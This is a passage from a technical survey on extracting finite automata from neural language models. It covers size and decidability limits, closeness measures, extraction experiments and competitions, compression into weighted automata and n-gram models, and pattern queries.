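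Comparing the two models' DFAs also showed that the smaller model could leave brackets unclosed, while the larger one excluded valid strings, such as 00000, in one language. The results depend on the sampler as well as the model. On strings that repeat "10", the smaller model's DFA revealed two errors with top-p at 0.9 and more than 500 with top-p at 0.95.

The method failed on balanced brackets of two types nested up to four deep. Fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were correct, and L*-NSP passed 1,000 states without finding a DFA that fitted its sample. An intermediate DFA with about 384 states predicted all the labels for 64% of new strings. The time to fill in the table grows with the product of the numbers of states, suffixes and symbols, and for some poorly trained transformers the algorithm had not finished after a day. Large language models usually have vocabularies of tens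 of thousands of tokens, which would multiply that time. Their supports may also not be regular, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

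## How small and how accurate an extracted automaton can be

L*-NSP can pass 1,000 states without fitting its sample, as it did on nested brackets, either because no finite automaton matches the model or because the one that does is too large. For a network running on a real computer, an exact automaton almost always exists, and its size is the obstacle.

### Counting configurations

A recurrent network computes its next-token distribution from its state vector. A vector of D b-bit numbers has at most 2^(bD) possible values, and each value can serve as a state of a PDFA. A transformer with a bounded context computes its distribution from a limited number of tokens, so each possible context can be a state. In both cases, the PDFA has a finite number of states and reproduces the network exactly.

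It is also useless in practice. With an alphabet of 50,000 tokens, the number of prefixes grows as follows:

| Length of prefix | Number of prefixes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion |
| 3 | 125 trillion |

Each state also needs 50,000 next-token probabilities. At two bytes per probability, the states for prefixes of length 3 would take up 12.5 million terabytes. A context of 1,000 tokens, which is short for a current model, allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prefixes. Minimisation removes few states, because a trained network rarely has exactly equivalent ones.

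### Why a small network can need a large automaton

Svete and Cotterell's theorem relates the number of neurons in a simplified recurrent network, whose neurons each output 0 or 1, to the number of states in an equivalent PDFA. A network with D neurons has 2^D possible state vectors, so the PDFA needs at most 2^D states. This limit is about a million states for 20 neurons and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000.

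In the other direction, a PDFA with N states over k symbols can be turned into such a network with N · k neurons, one for each pair of a state and the symbol that led to it. The two-state example needs four neurons. The neuron for the pair (q1, b) switches on when the current state has a transition to q1 on b and the symbol just read is b. After the string "ab", it is the only active neuron, and the output layer turns it into the probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

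For an arbitrary PDFA with N states, the number of neurons has to grow in proportion to N. DFAs need fewer neurons. Indyk showed in 1995 that a number proportional to √N is enough for a fixed alphabet. A PDFA needs more because it can have an unrelated distribution at every state, and the network has to store them all. So the 2^D states of a network with D neurons cannot have arbitrary distributions, since one output matrix produces all of them. An automaton cannot express this shared structure and lists each distribution separately.

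Networks of this kind are also limited to distributions that a deterministic automaton (PDFA) can define, so none of them can represent the earlier model that flips a coin and then emits only a's. Trained networks have graded activations instead of 0s and 1s, which raises the bound to 2^(16D) states for 16-bit numbers.

The gap is wider for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some families of languages have fixed-precision transformers of polynomial size, while the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially large. A double exponential such as 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 10³⁰⁸ at n = 10. For some of these families, recurrent networks must also be exponentially larger than the transformer. No extraction method can produce a small exact automaton for every small transformer, though these are worst cases and a transformer trained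 on text may behave more simply.

### What no algorithm can decide

When an exact automaton is too large and a smaller one is used instead, no algorithm can compute how far the smaller one is from the network for general recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can decide for every pair of recurrent language models whether they define the same string probabilities. The proof concerns single-layer networks with rational weights and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and it assumes exact arithmetic and strings of unlimited length.

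The proof relies on a 1995 result by Siegelmann and Sontag that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One neuron can store a stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, and two stacks are enough for a Turing machine. The network has a signal that stays at 0 unless the machine halts, and equals 1 at the step when it does. Chen and colleagues use an alphabet whose only symbol is a, set the score of a to 0 and set the score of the end symbol to the halting signal. While the signal is 0, each symbol has probability 1/2. If the machine halts after T steps, the probability of ending at that step rises to about 0.73.

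The machine therefore never halts if and only if the network is equivalent to one that always gives the symbol a and the end symbol equal probability. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether two such networks are equivalent. Minimisation is also undecidable, because the network can be reduced to zero neurons exactly when the machine never halts. Deterministic automata, by contrast, can be minimised in time proportional to the number of transitions times the logarithm of the number of states.

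Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the argument to extraction by replacing the trivial network with a one-state PDFA that emits a or ends, each with probability 1/2. Deciding whether this PDFA defines the same distribution as a given network would again solve the halting problem. No algorithm can therefore compute any distance between PDFAs and such networks, because a distance is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. It is also undecidable whether a network gives some string accepted by a given DFA a probability of at least c, which would be useful to know for verification.

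Limiting the length of the strings makes equivalence decidable but not easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that checking agreement on all strings of up to m symbols is EXP-hard, so the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the input in the worst case. Part of the difficulty is that the theorem counts the digits of m in binary, so a limit of one million adds only 20 digits to the input but allows the simulated machine a million steps. With a single-letter alphabet, a check up to length 1,000 involves only 1,001 strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings makes the check hard however m is encoded.

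### A distance that can be computed

Marzouk and de la Higuera give an algorithm for consistent networks, meaning those whose finite strings have a total probability of 1. It decides whether such a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c in the probability they assign to any single string. The algorithm compares the two probabilities one string at a time. It can stop once the strings seen so far have a total probability of at least 1 − c under both models, because no remaining string can then have a probability above c under either.

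If a network behaves roughly like the two-state example, this is practical for c = 0.1, because the 127 strings of up to six symbols have a total probability of 0.907. For c = 0.01, the search has to reach strings of 13 symbols, of which there are 8,192. The method requires knowing in advance that the network is consistent, and Chen and colleagues prove that consistency is also undecidable.

With a limit on string length, the same comparison is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The proof encodes a logical formula in a probabilistic automaton, and each n-bit string represents an assignment of true or false to the formula's n variables. The more clauses an assignment satisfies, the further the automaton's probability for that string is from the network's. The difference can exceed a certain threshold only if some assignment satisfies every clause. The result also holds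 for finite-precision networks. The network in the proof ignores its input, so the hardness comes entirely from the automaton. That automaton is non-deterministic, so the proof does not cover comparison with a PDFA.

### How far the theorems apply to deployed models

The undecidability proofs rely on a neuron that can hold a stack of any depth. A 16-bit number can hold at most eight base-4 digits, so a deployed network that uses such numbers cannot run the construction for long. It also has finitely many configurations, so equivalence is decidable in principle by searching through all of them. The theorems rule out a general algorithm for idealised networks, but they don't show that any particular trained network is impossible to check.

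For deployed models, the complexity results that hold at fixed precision matter more. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether one accepts any string at all. In the worst case, algorithms for these problems need memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size. An extraction method can avoid this memory requirement by exploiting special structure in the network or by settling for statistical evidence. The methods for language models described so far rely on statistical evidence, and its value depends on how they measure the automaton's closeness to the model.

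### Four measures of closeness

There is no agreed measure. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, a master's thesis, attributes this partly to the different purposes of extraction and partly to the experiments themselves, whose outcome depends on how the network was trained as well as on the extraction. Let P be the network's distribution and Q the automaton's. Four measures are common:

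- **Agreement** is the share of sampled strings or positions at which both models give the same answer, such as the same label or the same most likely next token.
- **Total variation** is ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|, summed over all strings w. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of strings.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w)), the average log ratio of the two probabilities over strings that the network generates. It is infinite if the network can produce a string that the automaton cannot.
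- **Worst-case error** is the largest difference |P(w) − Q(w)| for any string, which Marzouk and de la Higuera call the Chebyshev distance. It can also mean the largest difference in any next-token probability after any prefix.

These measures can rank two automata in opposite ways. Suppose the network behaves exactly like the two-state example, and two extracted automata have the correct probabilities in q0 but not in q1. Automaton A never emits two b's in a row, and its probabilities in q1 are 0.444 for a, 0 for b and 0.556 for the end. Automaton B's are 0.46, 0.1 and 0.44.

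| Measure | Automaton A | Automaton B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with the same most likely symbol | 100% | 75% |
| Total variation | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| KL divergence | infinite | 0.007 |
| Largest error for a string | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Largest error for a next symbol | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Automaton A always predicts the right symbol, but it gives probability 0 to every string that contains bb, and the network produces such a string 7.9% of the time. In state q1, automaton B's probability for a is slightly higher than for the end symbol, while the network's is lower. Since a quarter of all positions are in q1, B gets a quarter of the predictions wrong, though its probabilities are close to the network's.

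We can compute the KL divergence of B position by position. Each visit to q1 contributes 0.0080, and a string visits q1 0.91 times on average, which gives 0.0073. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (0.060 for B), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. The converse is false, as A shows.

The largest error in a string's probability is almost the same for both automata, and it becomes nearly meaningless for longer texts. If neither model gives any string a probability above 0.001, the error cannot exceed 0.001, however different the models are. So the distance that Marzouk and de la Higuera show to be computable is of little use for ordinary text. The worst error in a next-token probability is more informative, but finding it may require checking every prefix.

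When errors are rare, the worst-case error can be large while the average errors are small. Suppose the network is the earlier variant that always stops after ten a's and a b, and the automaton is the original example. After that prefix, the network stops with probability 1 and the automaton with probability 0.5. Yet the total variation is only 0.00015 and the KL divergence 0.0002, and the most likely next symbol is the same at every position the network can reach.

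Length has the opposite effect, because small errors accumulate. If every next-token probability along a 500-token text is 1% too low, the probability of the whole text is too low by a factor of about 150.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

For compression, the natural measure is the KL divergence per token, averaged over the text that users write. This is the extra prediction loss from replacing the network with the automaton. If the program only outputs the most likely token, agreement on that token is enough, and A would be a perfect replacement for the example.

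A pattern query needs a bound on total variation, because that bound limits the error in the probability of any set of strings. For rare patterns and for steering generation, ratios of probabilities matter more, but none of the four measures bounds them.

In verification, total variation is enough for claims about the probability of a set of strings, but a claim about every prefix needs the worst-case error. Showing that something never happens requires an automaton that allows every string the network can produce. A finite KL divergence would guarantee this, but a network usually gives every string some probability, so the automaton could not forbid any string either. Claims that something never happens therefore make sense only for the set of strings that a sampler can still produce after truncation.

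For model stealing, it is usually enough for the automaton to agree with the language model on the inputs that interest the copyist. Most extraction experiments have reported agreement, so it is hard to tell from them how well an automaton would serve the other purposes.

### Natural-language classifiers

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, extracted automata from two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a gated memory. One LSTM sorted news titles into seven categories with 81% accuracy, and the other recognised toxic Wikipedia comments with 90% accuracy. Both networks were classifiers, so the automata had to reproduce a label for each text rather than a distribution over the next word.

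The researchers ran each network on its training texts and recorded the label probabilities after every word. They grouped these probabilities into 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments, and used the clusters as states. For each word, they counted how often it took the network from one cluster to another and converted the counts into a transition matrix.

The large vocabulary left most of these matrices nearly empty. The news titles contain 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words in total, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of the vocabulary occurs no more than about twice. With 40 states, a word seen twice leaves at least 38 rows of its matrix without data. Altogether the matrices have about 32 million entries. How the researchers filled the gaps made a large difference to the share of test texts on which automaton and network gave the same label:

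| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fill missing rows with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Fill with equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| Borrow from similar states or stay in place | 80% | 91% |
| Also add a chance of staying in place to every row | 82% | 92% |
| Also train on altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

With the third method, when the automaton has no data for a word, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and otherwise imitates states with similar label probabilities. This works for classification because many words barely affect the label. The altered sentences contain synonyms, especially for rare words, and a placeholder for unknown words. The whole procedure took 85 seconds for the titles and 315 seconds for the comments.

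We can infer little from these figures about extracting an automaton from a language model. A state that records only how toxic a comment seems so far is not enough to predict its next word, and a missing transition affects the rest of the text. When Weiss and colleagues extracted PDFAs for next-symbol prediction on the more realistic datasets, the automata matched the networks they came from less often.

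### The TAYSIR competition

Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues set a common test for extraction in spring 2023 (*TAYSIR Competition*, 2023). They trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 11 classifiers and 10 language models, including a few transformers. Participants received each network with its validation data and had to submit a simpler model, not necessarily an automaton. The score depended on how simple the submitted model was and how closely it approximated the network.

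The organisers left out networks that performed poorly on their own task and those that a simple baseline could already reproduce. The baseline clustered the hidden states into a DFA for classifiers and used spectral learning for language models. The remaining language models still had word error rates of 55% to 85%, so the next symbol they ranked most likely was usually wrong. If an automaton closely matched such a network, the extraction would have worked, but the automaton would describe the data no better than the network did.

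More than 40 teams registered for the TAYSIR competition, but only seven submitted models, over 700 in total. The testing-based method of Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won. It treats the network as a black box and builds a minimal automaton through active learning, in the tradition of L*. According to the competition's website, *Transformers+RNN*, the Neural-Checker team of Garat, Iturbide and colleagues came second, also using active learning and working with DFAs and PDFAs.

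All of this work was small in scale. The largest alphabet had 66 symbols, and the transformer in the language-modelling track had eight layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Later, restricted experiments on GPT-2 and Meta's models used much larger networks but still small alphabets.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method that turns trained transformers into short, readable programs instead of automata. The programs are written in a language modelled on the transformer's own operations. A program doesn't have to list every state, which matters if the equivalent automaton is doubly exponential in size. So far the method has worked for small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, and only for those that also handle inputs longer than those in their training data.

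## Compression into a smaller and faster automaton

A transformer with seven billion parameters does roughly seven billion multiplications for every token it generates. A PDFA needs only a table lookup and a change of state. Adding states uses more memory but doesn't slow down each step.

After each token x, a WFA with n states multiplies its row of state weights by the matrix M(x), which takes up to n² multiplications. To generate text, it also needs the probability of every possible next token, which takes n multiplications per token in the alphabet. With 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, the update takes one million multiplications and the distribution takes 50 million, far fewer than the transformer needs, so the WFA can be faster. But it may not be smaller. If its transition matrices have few zeros, they contain 50 billion numbers, about seven times as many as the transformer has parameters.

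### Speech recognition and phone keyboards

A speech recogniser compares many candidate transcriptions as the audio comes in, and it needs a probability for each possible next word of each candidate. An automaton makes these probabilities fast to look up. It also keeps the number of candidates down, because when two candidates reach the same state, the recogniser can discard the less likely one. A recurrent network rarely allows this, because two candidates almost never lead to the same state vector.

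Back-off n-gram models were still the dominant technology in speech recognition in 2000, according to *Entropy-based Pruning of Backoff Language Models*. Such a model stores probabilities only for selected word sequences. If a trigram model has no entry for "mat" after "on the", it multiplies the probability of "mat" after "the" by a weight stored with "on the". The automaton represents this step with a failure transition, which leads from the state for "on the" to the state for "the" without reading a word. The program follows it only if the current state has no transition for the next word. Without failure transitions, every state would need a transition for each word in the vocabulary.

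Once neural language models predicted text better than n-gram tables, researchers tried to transfer the networks' probabilities into such tables. Suresh, Roark, Riley and Schogol review several attempts in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*. In 2011 Deoras and colleagues generated text with a recurrent network and trained an n-gram model on it. In 2012 Lecorvé and Motlicek grouped a recurrent network's state vectors into a finite set of states and used back-off to limit the number of transitions. In 2014 two groups, led by Arisoy and by Adel, trained several neural networks with contexts of different lengths and used them to fill the levels of a back-off table. *Investigation on N-gram Approximated RNNLMs for Recognition of Morphologically Rich Speech* (2019) applied the idea to speech recognition in languages with many word forms, and *On the N-gram Approximation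 of Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) applied it to pre-trained models.

Phone keyboards pose a similar decoding problem because the software must infer the intended words from imprecise touches. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) describes a decoder built from transducers, which are automata that produce output as they read. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) notes that decoding usually runs on the phone itself, which strictly limits model size. According to *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019), the language model typically takes up at most ten megabytes and contains at most 1.5 million n-grams and fewer than 200,000 single words.

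For keyboards, conversion also has a privacy benefit. The best training data is what users type, but collecting it on a server may be unacceptable. In federated learning, each phone uses its own data to compute updates to a shared neural network and sends only the updates to the server. The server combines them, converts the trained network into an n-gram automaton and sends the automaton back to the phones.

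### The best weights for a given structure

The conversion method in the 2019 keyboard work comes from Suresh and colleagues. They separate an automaton's structure (its states and transitions) from the probabilities on those transitions. An application may dictate the structure. For example, a voice assistant could use a small DFA that accepts the phrases people use to set an alarm, and a general language model would supply the probabilities of the different hours. Otherwise, the structure can come from an n-gram table built from training text or from text the network generated.

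For a fixed deterministic structure, the KL divergence from the source model P to the automaton Q is a sum over pairs of states:

KL divergence = Σ γ(s, q) · Σ P(x | s) ln(P(x | s) / Q(x | q))

The outer sum runs over source states s and automaton states q, and the inner sum over symbols x, including the end. The factor γ(s, q) is the expected number of times per string that the source is in s while the automaton is in q. It depends on the structure but not on the automaton's probabilities. Each state's distribution can therefore be optimised separately, and the best choice is

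Q(x | q) = c(x, q) / Σ c(y, q), where c(x, q) = Σ γ(s, q) · P(x | s)

Here c(x, q) is the expected number of times per string that symbol x comes next when the automaton is in state q. The best automaton therefore uses the source's average next-symbol frequencies at each state. Weiss and colleagues apply the same formula when they average over the prefixes in a cluster, but they include only the prefixes in their table. The automaton's structure must allow every string the source can produce, or the divergence is infinite.

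As an example, we can compress the two-state example into a single state with a loop on a and a loop on b. Write n₀ and n₁ for the expected numbers of visits to q0 and q1 per string. Every string starts with a visit to q0, and all other visits come from transitions:

n₀ = 1 + 0.5 n₀ + 0.4 n₁

n₁ = 0.3 n₀ + 0.1 n₁

The solution is n₀ = 30/11 and n₁ = 10/11. Multiplying the visits by the probabilities at each state gives the expected counts:

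| State | Visits | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 30/11 | 15/11 | 9/11 | 6/11 |
| q1 | 10/11 | 4/11 | 1/11 | 5/11 |
| Total | 40/11 | 19/11 | 10/11 | 1 |

Dividing the totals by 40/11 gives the best one-state automaton, which emits a with probability 0.475 and b with probability 0.25, and ends with probability 0.275. Each visit to q0 adds 0.0167 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the divergence, and each visit to q1 adds 0.1385. Over all visits, the divergence is about 0.171 nats per string. Nearly three quarters of this comes from q1, which accounts for only a quarter of positions.

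The one-state automaton produces the right average number of a's and b's per string but ignores their order. It gives "ab" a probability of 0.033 instead of 0.075.

Researchers usually report a language model's quality as its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln(probability) per token. Lower values are better, and a model that chose uniformly among 100 tokens would have a perplexity of 100. The two-state example has a perplexity of 2.74 on its own strings, and the one-state version has a perplexity of 2.87 on the same strings.

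### Counting with a neural source

When the source is an automaton, a program can compute the expected counts exactly from the product of source and target. An LSTM has far too many states for this, so Suresh and colleagues estimate the counts from sampled sentences. They run the target automaton alongside each sentence and, at every position, add the network's whole next-word distribution to the counts of the automaton's current state. Deoras and colleagues used only the words the network generated, although the network has to compute the whole distribution to generate them. The newer method therefore gets more information from each sentence in about the same time.

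Failure transitions complicate the second step. The probabilities stored for "the" also affect every longer context that backs off to "the", so the simple formula is no longer optimal in general. Suresh and colleagues use an iterative algorithm instead. It settles at a point where small changes bring no improvement, but that point may not be the best solution overall.

They tested the algorithm on a trigram model built from 132 million words of English broadcast news, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words and two million n-grams. When they approximated this model with an automaton of the same structure, the result had the same perplexity as the original, 144.4. They also compared the algorithm with entropy pruning, which removes n-grams one after another according to how little each removal increases the KL divergence. Keeping the pruned structure but recomputing its probabilities improved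 the perplexity at every size:

| N-grams kept | Entropy pruning | Same structure, new probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 205.7 | 198.3 |
| 500,000 | 177.3 | 173.0 |
| 1 million | 157.4 | 155.7 |
| 1.5 million | 149.0 | 148.4 |

### How much of a network's quality survives

For the main experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 1,024 units on the broadcast news. They repeated the experiment on 13 million words of Polish parliamentary proceedings. All the models in this table are n-gram automata, and the sampling methods used 32 million sentences:

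| Method | English perplexity | Polish perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram model from the training text | 144.4 | 185.5 |
| N-gram model from LSTM samples | 151.8 | 189.3 |
| Method of Arisoy and colleagues | 159.6 | 197.8 |
| Method of Adel and colleagues | 146.7 | 187.1 |
| New method, structure from the training text | 140.8 | 181.4 |
| New method, structure from LSTM samples | 143.9 | 177.0 |

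Only the new method did better than an ordinary n-gram model trained directly on the text. For English, one million sampled sentences were enough to beat that model when the structure came from the training text. For Polish, taking the structure from the samples worked better, perhaps because the training text was much smaller.

Measured in log probability per word, the best automaton keeps only about 3% of the English LSTM's advantage over the ordinary n-gram model. The LSTM has a perplexity of 60.5, and on average the automaton gives a 20-word sentence a probability about 20 million times lower than the LSTM does. The automaton is much smaller, though, with two million stored n-grams, while the LSTM has about 80 million parameters, judging by its dimensions.

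A better algorithm for choosing the probabilities would not help much. Suresh and colleagues fitted the probabilities of the two-million-n-gram structure to the test text itself, and the perplexity was still 121.1. If their algorithm found the true optimum, no other probabilities can do better on that text with this structure. They then built a trigram structure with 11 million n-grams from the test text and filled it with the LSTM's probabilities, and the perplexity fell to 81. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing in advance which word sequences will occur, but it shows that most of the loss comes from the structure. Suresh and colleagues do not offer a general way to find a better structure.

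### Compressing automata further

The same algorithm can shrink a model that is already an automaton. One experiment used a vocabulary list for keyboards, stored as a tree that spells out every word in the training text letter by letter, with its probability. Minimisation reduces the tree from 820,000 transitions to 378,000. Suresh and colleagues also merged all states that allow the same endings, even if the endings have different probabilities, and then recomputed the probabilities. This left 283,000 transitions and exactly the same words. The average number of bits needed to encode a character rose only from 1.557 to 1.560.

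Merging states was less useful for the word-level trigram model with a million n-grams. It removed 7% of the transitions but raised the perplexity from 155.7 to 156.4. Merging the states of a slightly larger model gave a perplexity of 154.9, about half a percent lower than the original model's, with about as many transitions.

Another experiment converted a word trigram model into a character model that predicts each character from the previous four. This is useful when a data owner releases only frequent word sequences to prevent anyone from tracing them to a particular document. With exact expected counts, the character model needed 1.99 bits per character. Training the same structure on a million sampled strings gave 2.36 bits. Two somewhat larger models trained directly on the text needed 2.01 and 2.04 bits.

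### Running times of an extracted WFA

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) measured how much faster a weighted finite automaton (WFA) runs than the network it was extracted from. The networks were LSTMs with two layers of 50 units that read a string and output one number between 0 and 1, so they were not language models. However, the speed of a WFA depends little on what its values mean.

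The extraction uses a version of L* for WFAs. A new prefix gets its own state only if its row in the table is not a weighted sum of existing rows. To look for counterexamples, the method fits a regression that predicts the WFA's state weights from the network's state vector. The search uses this prediction to choose which strings to try next and to skip regions it has already examined enough.

They trained the networks to imitate random WFAs, which guaranteed that a small automaton could fit. These are results for networks trained on uniformly sampled strings, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds:

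| Letters | States in the original WFA | Typical error | Average extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.015 | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 10 | 0.016 | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 0.021 | 89 minutes |
| 15 | 10 | 0.023 | 167 minutes (the limit) |

The typical error is the root mean squared difference between the network's output and the WFA's. A plain search through strings in order of length was about as accurate as the regression when given similar time. The regression did better when the training strings followed a restricted pattern, as real data often does.

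The extracted WFAs were about 1,300 times faster than the networks, averaging 0.023 milliseconds per string instead of 30. Okudono and colleagues attribute the difference to the WFAs' linear arithmetic and smaller size, but these can explain only part of it. An LSTM of this size needs about 30,000 multiplications per symbol, roughly 20 times the 1,400 or so needed by a WFA with 38 states, the average for the largest setting. The networks ran on a graphics processor and the WFAs on an ordinary processor, so much of the remaining difference is probably the fixed overhead of running a very small network on graphics hardware. For a large network, this overhead would matter less, but the WFA would also need many more states.

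Keeping the automaton small can make it less faithful to the network. One network was trained on nested brackets, with a target output that depended on how deeply they were nested, which no WFA can represent at every depth. At a low effort setting, the search produced a three-state WFA that recognised one level of nesting, and at a higher setting it produced a six-state WFA that recognised two.

### The best automaton of a given size

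Suresh and colleagues need a starting structure, and Okudono and colleagues add states until they find no more large errors. For compression, it would be more convenient to fix the number of states and compute the best WFA of that size, a problem called approximate minimisation. *Optimal Spectral-Norm Approximate Minimization of Weighted Finite Automata* (Balle, Lacroce and colleagues, 2021) solves it for WFAs over a one-letter alphabet. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) extends the solution to black-box language models, again over a one-letter alphabet.

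Both measure the distance between two models as the spectral norm of the difference between their Hankel matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1.

The model that flips a coin and then emits only a's is a convenient example because it uses just one letter. It gives the string of n a's the probability 0.4 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ. Its Hankel matrix has two non-zero singular values, 0.5952 and 0.0992, so an exact WFA needs two states. By a standard theorem, the smallest possible distance from the Hankel matrix to a rank-1 matrix is 0.0992, and truncating the singular value decomposition gives a matrix at that distance.

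However, the truncated matrix does not correspond to any automaton. In a Hankel matrix, the entry for the empty prefix and the suffix aa must equal the entry for the prefix a and the suffix a, because both are the value of the string aa. In the truncated matrix, these entries are 0.0986 and 0.064. Ordinary spectral learning handles such conflicts by fitting the transition matrices as closely as possible, but the resulting WFA need not be the best of its size.

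For a one-letter alphabet, a theorem that Adamyan, Arov and Krein published in 1971 removes the conflict. It shows that some Hankel matrix of rank k is as close to the original as any matrix of rank k can be. In the example, this matrix belongs to a one-state WFA that gives a string of n a's the value 0.446 × 0.5ⁿ, and its distance from the original is exactly 0.0992.

A black box makes this harder, because nobody can fill in an infinite matrix by querying, and its rank may be infinite too. Lacroce and colleagues query the model on all strings up to length n, set the remaining entries to zero and compute the best k-state WFA for the resulting matrix. They prove that

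error ≤ smallest possible error + 2 × (probability of strings longer than n)

For the coin model, 21 queries cover all strings of up to 20 symbols. Longer strings have a total probability of 0.0046, so the error is within 0.0092 of the optimum. Since the method uses only string probabilities, it would work for transformers as well as recurrent networks. The proof also requires that two neighbouring singular values differ, which a small random change to the matrix ensures.

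The best WFA in this norm need not be the best one for compression. For the coin model, we can compare it with the best one-state PDFA by KL divergence, which emits a with probability 0.68 and ends with probability 0.32:

| String | Coin model | Best in spectral norm | Best in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.32 |
| a | 0.16 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| aa | 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
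| ten a's | 0.0107 | 0.0004 | 0.0068 |
| Total for all strings | 1 | 0.893 | 1 |

The spectral solution is much closer for the empty string, which is the most likely string, but its value for the string of ten a's is about 25 times too low. It is not a probability distribution either, although here rescaling would make it one.

A more serious obstacle is that the method works only for one-letter alphabets, so it cannot yet compress a model of ordinary text. With one letter, a string is determined by its length, and a Fourier transform turns the model into a function of one complex variable, which the 1971 theorem requires. This fails with two letters, because ab and ba are different strings of the same length. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2022) sets out two requirements for an extension, a reformulation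 in terms of operators for which order matters and a version of the theorem that shows how to construct the best approximation. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) still covers a single letter. It also leaves open how the spectral norm relates to measures such as word error rate, because that comparison makes sense only with several letters.

### Smaller networks as an alternative

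Quantisation and distillation also compress a network, but the result is still a network. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces a model with seven billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, and the model still uses its whole context. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the output of a larger one, and without the owner's permission it can be a form of model stealing. Distillation often minimises the same KL divergence as Suresh and colleagues do. But a distilled network computes its distributions from shared parameters, so it can use a long context that never occurred in training, whereas a back-off automaton would fall back on the last word or two.

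The extraction studies don't show that an automaton is better than a neural network of the same size or speed. Suresh and colleagues compare their automata only with other n-gram models, and Okudono and colleagues leave the comparison with quantisation and distillation to future work. In the machine translation experiments of *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016), neural language models beat a compact n-gram model by one point of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when both had to fit into one gigabyte of memory. Without the limit, the n-gram model was clearly better, but this probably no longer holds because neural models have improved greatly since then.

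Quantisation and distillation are now the usual ways to compress large language models, and automata don't replace these models for general text. Automata are still useful as small components where a decoder needs very fast lookups. *NGPU-LM* (2025), for example, stores an n-gram model as a graph on a graphics processor to steer a speech recogniser towards words that are likely in a given context. The n-gram probabilities come from counts in text, so this automaton supplements the neural recogniser rather than compressing it. Researchers still distil language models into automata, particularly hidden Markov models, but mainly to steer the original model's output.

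## Pattern queries on a language model

A pattern query can return the most likely texts that fit a pattern and the total probability of all texts that fit it. Analysts usually write the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. In `(a|b)*bb(a|b)*`, the bar means "or" and the star means any number of repetitions, so the expression describes all strings over a and b that contain bb. A standard algorithm converts any regular expression into a DFA.

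### The exact answer on an automaton

The DFA for strings that contain bb has three states. It is in the first if bb has not appeared and the last symbol was not b, and in the second if bb has not appeared but the last symbol was b. It enters the third when it reads bb, and never leaves it. In the product with the two-state example, the first DFA state occurs only with q0 and the second only with q1. After bb the string matches however it continues, and the example always stops eventually, so the probability of a match is 1 from then on. Write x₀ and x₁ for the probabilities of a match from q0 and q1 before bb has appeared:

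x₀ = 0.5 x₀ + 0.3 x₁

x₁ = 0.4 x₀ + 0.1

The first equation gives x₀ = 0.6 x₁, and substituting this into the second gives x₁ = 5/38. The example therefore produces a string containing bb with probability x₀ = 3/38, or about 0.079.

The product automaton also gives the most likely matches. If each transition has length −ln(probability), the lengths along a path add up to −ln of the string's probability, so the shortest path to an accepting end spells the most likely match. The first four are bb (0.015), abb (0.0075), aabb (0.00375) and bba (0.0024). The ten most likely matches have a total probability of 0.038, about half of the answer, and the rest is spread over infinitely many longer and rarer strings.

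If the automaton only approximates a network, the answer inherits its errors. The approximations of the two-state example from earlier calculations give very different answers:

| Automaton | Probability of a string containing bb |
|---|---|
| Two-state example | 0.079 |
| Automaton B, slightly wrong probabilities in q1 | 0.083 |
| Best one-state automaton for compression | 0.154 |
| Automaton A, never two b's in a row | 0 |

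Automaton A's perfect next-symbol predictions don't help here, and the one-state automaton nearly doubles the answer because it ignores the order of the symbols.

### Search and sampling on a network

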